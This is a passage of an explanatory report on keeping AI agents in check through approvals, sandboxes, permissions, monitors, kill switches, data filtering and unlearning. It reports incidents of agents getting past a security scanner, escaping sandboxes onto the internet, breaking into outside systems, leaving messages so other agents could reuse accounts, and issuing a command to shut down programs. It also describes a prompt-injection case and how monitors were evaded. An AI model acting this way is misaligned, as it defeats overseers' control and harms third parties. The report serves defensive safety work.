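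Careful operators may do better, because the testers were in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automated reviewer beats manual approval. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that a retailer who approves 25 large payments a month will read them more closely than one who has to approve all 500.

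People also seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Users must reject some of those plans for their quality rather than their safety. Still, a retailer might do better to approve a weekly list of payments, with the matching order beside each, than to answer a separate request for every payment.

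Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. Watching works when the agent is writing a program, because the user can still correct it, but interrupting the agent after it has made a bank transfer is too late.

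The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that putting Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84 percent in internal use. The agent could work freely on the project's files and had to ask only to reach something outside. At that rate, a developer who used to see 200 requests would see 32, and these would be the ones most worth reading.

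Automated approval goes further by letting a second model decide which actions to allow. Claude Code's auto mode asks the user only if the agent needs permission to continue or has made no progress after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the second model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. The model was designed, for example, to stop an agent that is asked to "cancel my job" and picks the job with the most similar name, which may belong to somebody else. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

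### Harmful combinations of permitted acts

Permissions usually apply to one action at a time, but some harms take several actions together. If the retailer also let the invoice agent create purchase orders, the agent could create an order to match a false invoice and then pay the invoice. Accountants prevent this by never giving one employee both powers, and the retailer can do the same by using separate agents. The number of pairs of permissions grows quickly, from 15 with six permissions to 435 with 30, and few operators would check them all.

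Anthropic missed a risky combination of permissions in Claude Cowork. The agent could read the files in a user's folder and connect to Anthropic's service, which it needs to run. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the folder could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic now allows only requests that carry the session's token. It also treats approving a destination as granting permission to use every function available there.

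While working on a problem, OpenAI's long-running model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and a security scanner blocked it. On its own, the model then combined steps that each looked acceptable and got past the scanner. Rules about the origin of data can catch some such combinations, but Summers and colleagues leave to future work the harms that develop over many steps. OpenAI responded by monitoring the whole sequence of actions.

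### Authority passed to other agents

Agents often delegate part of a task to another agent, called a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives the first agent's instructions in the same form as a user's request, so a step that no user wanted can look authorised. Anthropic therefore has its automated reviewer check a task when the agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. The reviewer checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, because the sub-agent may have read a planted instruction while working.

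Delegation can also improve security if each sub-agent gets fewer permissions than the agent that created it. The retailer could have a sub-agent with no access to the payment system read the invoices and return only an order number and an amount. An instruction planted in an invoice would then reach an agent that cannot pay anyone. This advantage disappears if the main agent trusts whatever the sub-agent returns. Anthropic warns that an attacker could exploit a system that trusts a sub-agent's summary more than the web page it came from.

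Agents can pass on authority without formally delegating anything. One agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Revoking the first agent's access would not have closed those accounts. An operator who withdraws an agent's permissions therefore needs a record of every account, key and scheduled task the agent has set up.

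### Permissions that nobody withdraws

People who tire of approval requests often grant a standing permission. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one for running commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones, but they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

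The invoice agent could accumulate access in the same way. The retailer might let it edit the supplier register during a busy week in December and forget to withdraw the permission in January. The false e-mail about a new bank account would then work. If every added permission lapsed after seven days unless renewed, the access would end even if the retailer forgot about it. Renewals take time, and the retailer may start granting them out of habit, so they are best kept for permissions that can cause irreversible harm.

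Companies have similar trouble with their own systems. In the spring of 2026, as part of its security programme, Anthropic cut the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to customer data or to the files that make up its models.

An unchanged permission can also become excessive as the agent using it becomes more capable. The UK AI Security Institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. The retailer could apply the same rule by having all of the invoice agent's permissions expire whenever the developer replaces the underlying model.

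## Monitoring the agent and interrupting it automatically

An agent can do some kinds of harm using only the permissions it needs for its work. The invoice agent has to pay registered suppliers, so its permissions cannot stop it from paying one of them for goods that never arrived. A monitor, a separate program that examines what the agent does, might detect that the supplier's bills have suddenly doubled.

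Monitoring incapacitates an agent only if it stops the act before the harm occurs. The retailer loses nothing if the monitor halts a fraudulent payment before it leaves the shop's account, but the money is already gone if an alert arrives the next morning. Late detection is still useful, because the retailer can try to recover the money and penalties on operators are more effective when fraud is more likely to be detected. But it does not raise r, the share of harmful acts that a restriction blocks.

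For a monitor, r can be written as

r = c·d·s

where c is the share of harmful acts that happen where the monitor is running, d is the share of those acts that it flags, and s is the share of flagged acts that the system stops in time. If c is 0.9, d is 0.95 and s is 0.5, r is only about 0.43. A perfect classifier would raise r to 0.45, while stopping every flagged act in time would double it to about 0.86.

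In the Hugging Face incident, c was zero because OpenAI had not been monitoring the evaluations in which the attack began, though it had been monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

### From signal to stop

A monitor needs something to observe, such as the agent's commands, its written reasoning, the network traffic leaving the sandbox or the model's internal activity. Written reasoning is valuable because it may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the models that cheated recognised the conflict far more often in their reasoning than they disclosed it to the user.

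A classifier then scores the signal and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The software that runs the agent's commands can hold each command until the classifier has finished, and refuse to run any that the classifier flags.

Blocking one command may not be enough, because the agent can try another way. If the monitor has a 95 percent chance of catching each attempt, an agent that makes ten independent attempts has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one past it. Ending the task after the first flag prevents further attempts. A person can then review what happened, look for damage from earlier steps and decide whether to restart the work.

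The classifier that Anthropic described in August 2026 looks for a model that is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or that has unexpectedly obtained internet access. When it detects this, it blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Those reviews could find a faulty environment, but too late to interrupt the run.

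In OpenAI's system, also from August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power to examine the agent's actions, reasoning and the whole course of its work. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

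An hour is fast enough to stop some harms but much too slow to stop others. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate comes from a retrospective test, run after OpenAI had used its findings from the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour. A day's warning would still have left ample time to pause the runs. The retailer's agent, by contrast, could release all 500 of the month's payments within an hour.

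The retailer could give a slow monitor more time by delaying the effects of the agent's actions. If the payment system held every transfer until five o'clock, an alert at three would be early enough to stop a transfer the agent had ordered at noon. Few suppliers would mind the wait, but a delay of several hours would be a much bigger problem for an agent that answers customers' questions.

### How many stops are justified

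When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions that even an accurate monitor stops are harmless. Suppose an operator's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 95 percent of the harmful actions and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, and every flag stops the agent. On average, it catches 9.5 harmful actions and makes about 1,000 false stops, so about one stop in 106 is justified.

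The operator can reduce false stops by raising the threshold for a flag, but the monitor will then miss more harm. The following figures are invented to show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions missed | False stops | Justified stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
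| High | 70% | 0.01% | 3 | 100 | 1 in 15 |

The high threshold has the highest proportion of justified stops but isn't necessarily the best choice. If each missed act causes $100,000 of harm and each false stop costs $20, the total cost is $210,000 at the low threshold, $70,000 at the medium one and $302,000 at the high one. If only one of these figures changes, the low threshold becomes better than the medium one when the harm per missed act exceeds $450,000, and the high threshold does when a false stop costs more than about $278.

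Long tasks make false stops harder to tolerate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a task of 1,000 harmless actions has about a 63 percent chance of at least one false stop, if errors are independent. At 0.01 percent, the chance is still almost 10 percent. Real systems can have higher rates. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions.

Reviewing actions in several stages can increase the share of stops that are justified without much loss of detection. Suppose a second, slower classifier examines the roughly 1,010 actions that the medium threshold flags. If it confirms 99 percent of the harmful ones and clears 95 percent of the harmless ones, about 9.4 justified stops and 50 false ones remain, so about one stop in six is justified. The operator runs the slower classifier on only about a thousandth of all actions.

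The example assumes that the second classifier makes different mistakes from the first. It also does not specify what the agent does while the second classifier checks a flagged action. If every flagged action is held, each false alarm causes a short delay, but if the action proceeds, a correct verdict may come too late to stop it. OpenAI puts the computing overhead of its staged system at roughly 20 percent of the usage it monitors, though the figure varies widely between types of work.

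### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring of an agent worked, but its mechanism for interrupting the agent did not. The agent was in a training run and had to find information about a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored web pages. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the agent first tried to reach outside search engines when its own search tool returned irrelevant results. Those attempts failed, but the agent then found a gap in the network filtering that let it send questions to a public chatbot.

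The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France. The times below are from Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

| Time after the first successful query | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The monitoring system issues an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges it |
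| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff stop the run by hand |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it kept going. An instant alert would have saved only 12 minutes, while a working automatic stop would have saved about two and a half hours. As far as the reports show, the agent used its access for little more than trivia, but a more dangerous agent could have done a lot in that time.

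OpenAI's August rule gave responders to the most severe alerts 30 minutes before they were expected to pause the activity. This run continued for about five times that long after its alert. Such a rule depends on somebody acting when the time is up. A timer that pauses the run unless a person cancels it would still work if the reviewer were distracted or unsure, provided the operator had tested it with a deliberate false alarm.

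The company's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded". This was correct here, but the assumption covered only detection. The training process was also already set to penalize the behaviour, which can change what a model does later but could not end the run in progress.

Further investigation also cast doubt on detection. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, which puts the alert at about 15 minutes after the first access, reports that OpenAI found other cases of agents reaching outside services by a similar route. The monitoring system had rated some of them less severe than the company expected. Reviewers had also sometimes judged an attempt to get online a failure because the agent didn't get the information it wanted, even though its requests had reached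 the outside service.

OpenAI permanently stopped training that model and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the company's second training pause in less than three months. The incident was also the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing stronger safeguards in August. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, questioned whether the company would find the root cause or apply a quick fix and resume.

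The company then added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent the same kind of access. It limited the network requests that sandboxes can make, began adding ways to detect abnormal ones, and reviewed its procedures for intervening. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after the company improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The two blocks reduce the need for a monitor to catch this particular failure, while the improved shutdown system should help with unforeseen failures.

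### Kill switches in law

American politicians had already begun to propose mandatory kill switches, which are ways of shutting AI systems down. Stan reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the companies in control of the switch, but another senator blocked the bill in September. On 18 September, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

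Experts consulted by Bloomberg doubt that an off switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world. These are designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. This objection applies to shutting down a whole model, which is harder than ending one training run.

OpenAI eventually stopped the September run by hand, but it lacked a reliable link between the alert and the stop. A law requiring it to have a switch would not have solved that problem. Regular checks of the kind California wants might have exposed this weakness if they had included sending an alert and measuring how long the system took to stop.

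### When detection comes weeks later

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and private files. Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data and that the portal doesn't handle medical records or individual payments.

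OpenAI found the case only on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after that. By then there was nothing left to interrupt, and a faster review would not have kept the agent out of the portal.

The review was still worth doing because it allowed the Australian government to investigate which files the agent had opened and to close the gap. It also established who was responsible, which any penalty would require. But until the government knew about the access, it could do none of this, and anyone else who discovered the same weakness could have used it. More than a third of the delay came between OpenAI's discovery and its notice, and better monitoring would not have shortened that part.

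### The cost of stopping halfway

Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. Suppose a monitor stops the invoice agent just after it has released a payment and before it has recorded the payment in the accounts. A second agent that takes over the work may see the invoice listed as unpaid and pay it again. The rule that closes each order once the shop has paid for it would also prevent this second payment.

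Other interruptions are harder to repair. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deleting the old copies as it goes, stopping it partway may leave half the records in each database. It would be safer to delete nothing until the transfer is complete and someone has checked it. This takes more storage, but the operator could then stop the agent at any point without losing records.

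OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service for business customers that examines an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent continues to work, so an action may be complete before the monitor finds a problem. Stopping a conversation does not undo earlier actions, and there is no general way to resume it. The customer's own software must also stop sending out actions and not automatically retry the blocked work.

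Depending on how the customer connects to the model, the service may stop the agent automatically or only send alerts, and one widely used interface isn't covered by this monitoring system. A customer who sets up alerts might wrongly assume that the service will also stop the agent. Even a notice that OpenAI has registered a block doesn't confirm that the agent's work has stopped. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

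Pausing an agent usually wastes less time than ending its task. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model pauses the session and prompts the user to look more closely. If the alarm was false, the user can let the model continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and later adjusted it to interrupt less often. At five minutes of review each, 1,000 false pauses would take about 83 hours. If each false alarm instead ended the task and destroyed two hours of the agent's work, 2,000 hours of work would be lost.

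The safety of pausing an agent depends on how well the reviewer decides whether to let it continue. If about 105 stops in every 106 are false, the reviewer can reasonably expect the next one to be false too, and may stop reading carefully. Anthropic found a related problem when it screened its training environments for flaws that rewarded cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. An operator of a deployed agent could require a second person to agree before restarting anything that the monitor had rated as severe.

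### Whether monitors will keep up with the agents

OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and argues that this will let monitoring improve as agents do. Some evidence supports this. When the company replayed tasks in which its long-running model had misbehaved, the new monitor and other safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

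That judgement may be too favourable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. The replays covered few tasks, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

In its security tests before training resumed in October, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This leaves open whether agents could do so with more effort. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

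A stronger monitor will not help much if what it reads becomes less informative. Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The monitor would flag less reasoning in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell from the number of flags whether the model had stopped cheating. The developer could check this against records that the model does not write, such as network logs.

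Because of this danger, Anthropic changed its classifier for training environments so that training would not reward a model for evading it. The company also tries not to train models on their written reasoning, because that could teach them to hide it, but it found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of runs. In February, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the habit. The notes show that training can change how a model behaves towards whoever it expects to check its work, though they were not an attempt to disable a monitor.

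Throughout a long task, an agent must avoid every detector, while one detection may be enough to stop it. This gives monitoring an advantage when the detectors use different signals and a flag reliably leads to a stop. The advantage is much smaller when the agent can do harm in one quick action, or when a single flaw hides it from all the detectors.

OpenAI does not yet rely on monitors to make internet access safe during training. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company as saying that it keeps its most advanced models offline during training because of the current state of monitoring, alignment research, and the security of the internet.

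## Removing hazardous knowledge from the model

Developers use sandboxes, permissions and monitors to control a model that may already know how to do serious harm. They can also limit what the model knows. If a model has never learned how to make a virus more dangerous, it will be little help to someone who wants to do so, even when nobody is monitoring it.

Data filtering keeps hazardous documents out of the training data, while unlearning trains a finished model to remove hazardous knowledge it has already learned. People often confuse both with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in place.

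Filtering and unlearning aim to remove a model's ability to help with dangerous tasks, while refusal training only trains it to decline. The difference matters once someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses a question about bombs.

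### Filtering the training data

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which is a reason to filter the documents before training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested removing biology that could be relevant to biological weapons from training data. They trained several models from scratch, some on the full data and others on filtered versions. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

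The filter had two stages. The researchers first used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the hazardous subjects. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the work by EleutherAI, the research group behind it, the list had about 6,000 terms and the collection to be filtered had more than 400 million documents. A simple program searched every document in the collection for the terms and passed the roughly 90 percent that contained fewer than two.

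A document flagged for containing two or more terms might still be harmless, such as a news report about a hospital infection. So a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples scored each flagged document, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. They trained the models on the remaining text, repeating a little of it so that each model received the same amount. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

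The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining collection. The weak filter did the same during pretraining, but in a shorter final phase of training it used the classifier and so removed fewer documents.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
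| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Each multiple-choice question had four answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The filtered models did no better than this when the test scored each answer separately, but they scored about ten points above chance when they could compare the answers. Some of that gap may come from test-taking tricks instead of knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but some clues may have remained.

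The general scores barely changed, which is the strongest result in favour of filtering. However, the unfiltered model was not very capable. The researchers stopped training once it answered half of the original hazardous questions correctly. The questions also cover background knowledge rather than the practical skills needed to make a weapon.

### How much further training the filter withstood

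Someone who has a copy of a model can fine-tune it (train it further) to try to teach it what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on text about the hazardous subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the parameters) on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

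O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that the computing for one such run costs about $50. The main obstacle is more likely to be getting the material to train on. The researchers used existing documents from a project that had cost more than $200,000. These were relatively harmless stand-ins for truly dangerous material, which they expect would be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

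The result is also disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse under different test conditions. Their runs were much shorter than 10,000 steps. They don't dispute that the filtered model had less hazardous knowledge at release, but they argue that this doesn't guarantee slow learning afterwards. Developers should therefore not treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

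### Unlearning and the return of removed knowledge

Filtering requires the developer to train a model from scratch, which is very expensive for a large one. Unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result in an existing model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both a test and a method that much of the research on unlearning uses.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to dangerous ones. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which combines unlearning with refusal, counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cyber-security and 408 on chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues adapted the biology questions for their tests. If unlearning works, a model's score on WMDP should fall while its score on general knowledge stays the same.

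The accompanying method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. A model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, which it uses to predict what comes next. RMU trains the model to turn hazardous text into meaningless numbers while leaving the numbers for harmless text as they were. The model then does badly on hazardous questions because it can no longer process them properly.

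Later work suggests that much of the knowledge remains in the model after unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used several unlearning methods to reduce a model's accuracy on selected facts to zero. When retrained on a small part of those facts, the resulting models also recovered many of the others. In most of the models, some knowledge came back even after harmless training.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that accuracy on WMDP often returned to nearly its original level. In some cases, later training on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology texts are unlikely to have taught the model about computer attacks, so this is good evidence that unlearning had hidden the knowledge without erasing it.

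*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that a model treated with RMU regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining, averaged over biology and cyber-security. Some other methods seemed to resist retraining much better, but they had also destroyed the model's general abilities. A low score after retraining is therefore reassuring only if the model still works well on other subjects.

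Newer methods resist relearning somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had initially forgotten equally well and found that its method consistently reduced relearning but did not prevent it altogether. Unlearning may therefore block a large share of harmful acts when users can only query the model, but that share can fall sharply when they can retrain it.

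### More precise filters and larger models

If a long article on farming contains two sentences about a dangerous pathogen, a filter that removes whole documents has to either keep those sentences or discard the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology.

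The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest model with token filtering was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. On two sets of medical examination questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced the largest model's knowledge of biology but had no visible effect on its knowledge of more distant subjects.

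Filtering was also harder to undo than RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much retraining after the most thorough token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. For all the methods, larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, so the growing effect of filtering does not mean that large models are proportionally harder to restore.

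In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering by repeatedly adjusting the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting medical text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical retraining to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. But like Rathi and Radford's results, this result concerns medicine rather than weapons.

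In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested a case closer to the real problem. They filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent and preserved its useful abilities. Two-thirds of the advantage remained, so the filter did not come close to eliminating the dangerous knowledge.

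Size has the same effect in other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. When the training data left out viral proteins, larger models tended to lose more of their ability on tasks involving viruses.

These trends may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. All of these language models are also far smaller than the most capable ones now in use, and no public experiment has shown how well filtering works on models that large.

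Refusal training is still useful alongside filtering, because a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data, then gave the filtered and unfiltered models the same refusal training. The filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the model did worse and also refused many harmless requests.

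### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filters depend on correct labels, and labels are often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer who removed everything it flagged would discard more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

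Shilov and colleagues instead let the model learn the hazardous subject but confined that knowledge to a small part of the network. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a few components in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only those components. After training, they set the reserved components to zero, which removed much of the model's knowledge of biology and left most of its other knowledge intact.

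The method still works when some hazardous material is left unlabelled, because the reserved components absorb that material too. The researchers showed this with a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved components, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens.

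In the Wikipedia experiment, restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 350 steps of retraining after Shilov and colleagues' method, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 after RMU. Their method needed about 5 percent more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge. They describe the work as a proof of concept because their models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities.

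*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module to the network for each of four subjects: virology, cyber-security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch each module on or off, so a single training run gives 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

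The researchers trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, and switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering at every size. GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. In that case, a GRAM model with 800 million parameters predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 percent of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85 percent. The 60 percent figure partly reflects general language skills, which account for much of a small model's success at predicting specialised text.

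Roland and colleagues tested whether the knowledge could be recovered by retraining on only about half a million tokens, to represent an attacker with limited means. They expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could restore some of it, as with filtering. They don't know how the later stages of training, which turn a raw model into a useful assistant, would affect the separation.

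### An agent can look up what it was never taught

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't stop an agent from reading about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that trains a model to scramble its own processing of hazardous text, made them much worse at using the passages. But no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

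An agent with a search tool can look up hazardous knowledge that was removed from its model, so the effectiveness of removal depends on the agent's network limits. If a developer filters virology papers out of the training data but gives the agent free use of the web, the agent can read the same papers there. An allowlist or an offline copy of the web helps only if it leaves out those papers too. A user could also paste in a document, which no network limit would prevent.

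Search does not fully replace training, because a model that was never trained on a subject may fail to search for the right things or miss errors in its sources. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can read thousands of papers in the time a person needs to read one.

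### Why cyber knowledge is harder to remove

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering works for hazardous biology but not for toxic language, which a model can produce without special knowledge. A model can learn how cells divide and how vaccines work without learning which mutations helped a particular virus spread through the air.

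Knowledge of computer attacks is harder to separate from ordinary programming. To find a security flaw, a model has to understand what a program does and notice where it could go wrong, and it needs the same skill to fix the program. Removing everything that could help an attacker would also make the model worse at writing and repairing code. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

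Their own cyber-security module shows the difficulty. It learned from research papers on the subject, while the main network learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Switching off the module made the model worse at predicting such papers. This is some evidence that the model lost knowledge of the research, but it isn't a measure of the model's ability to break into computers.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws, which no document in their training data could have described. Filtering that data might have made the agents less skilled by removing accounts of similar attacks, but it could not have removed knowledge of these flaws. Developers therefore have to rely more on isolation, permissions and monitoring for cyber-security than they do for biological weapons.

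### Researchers who need the knowledge

Some people need dangerous knowledge for good reasons. A team that designs vaccines has to know how viruses infect cells and how they change, and a model that has lost this knowledge may be useless to the team. Most other users would never notice the loss. The average drop in usefulness per user can therefore be tiny even though the model becomes much less useful to a few people.

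Suppose removing virology from a model would cost 500 researchers $10,000 each a year, or $5 million in total. Suppose also that the unmodified model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause a $10 billion disaster, an expected harm of $10 million a year. If removal prevented 60 percent of that harm, it would reduce the expected harm by $6 million, for a net benefit of $1 million. If the developer could safely give 400 of the researchers a version that keeps the knowledge, the researchers' loss would fall to $1 million and the net benefit would rise to $5 million, minus the cost of checking who they are.

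A developer could provide such a version in several ways. With GRAM, it could switch on the virology module for approved laboratories and leave it off for everyone else. With filtering, it could train a separate copy of the model on the removed material. Rathi and Radford expect this to be fairly cheap for the developer but quite expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting approved users connect the filtered model to a database of restricted papers, which would turn the model's ability to use what it reads into an advantage.

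In each arrangement, the dangerous knowledge still exists somewhere. Anyone who stole GRAM's full set of modules would have the complete model, and an approved researcher could misuse the access or lose a password. The developer therefore still needs security and monitoring for the unrestricted version, but for far fewer users.

### Restrictions that travel with an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can run it on their own computers. Sandboxes, payment limits and monitors are separate from the parameters, so a person who downloads the model can run it without these controls. The developer cannot recall the copies if it later finds a problem.

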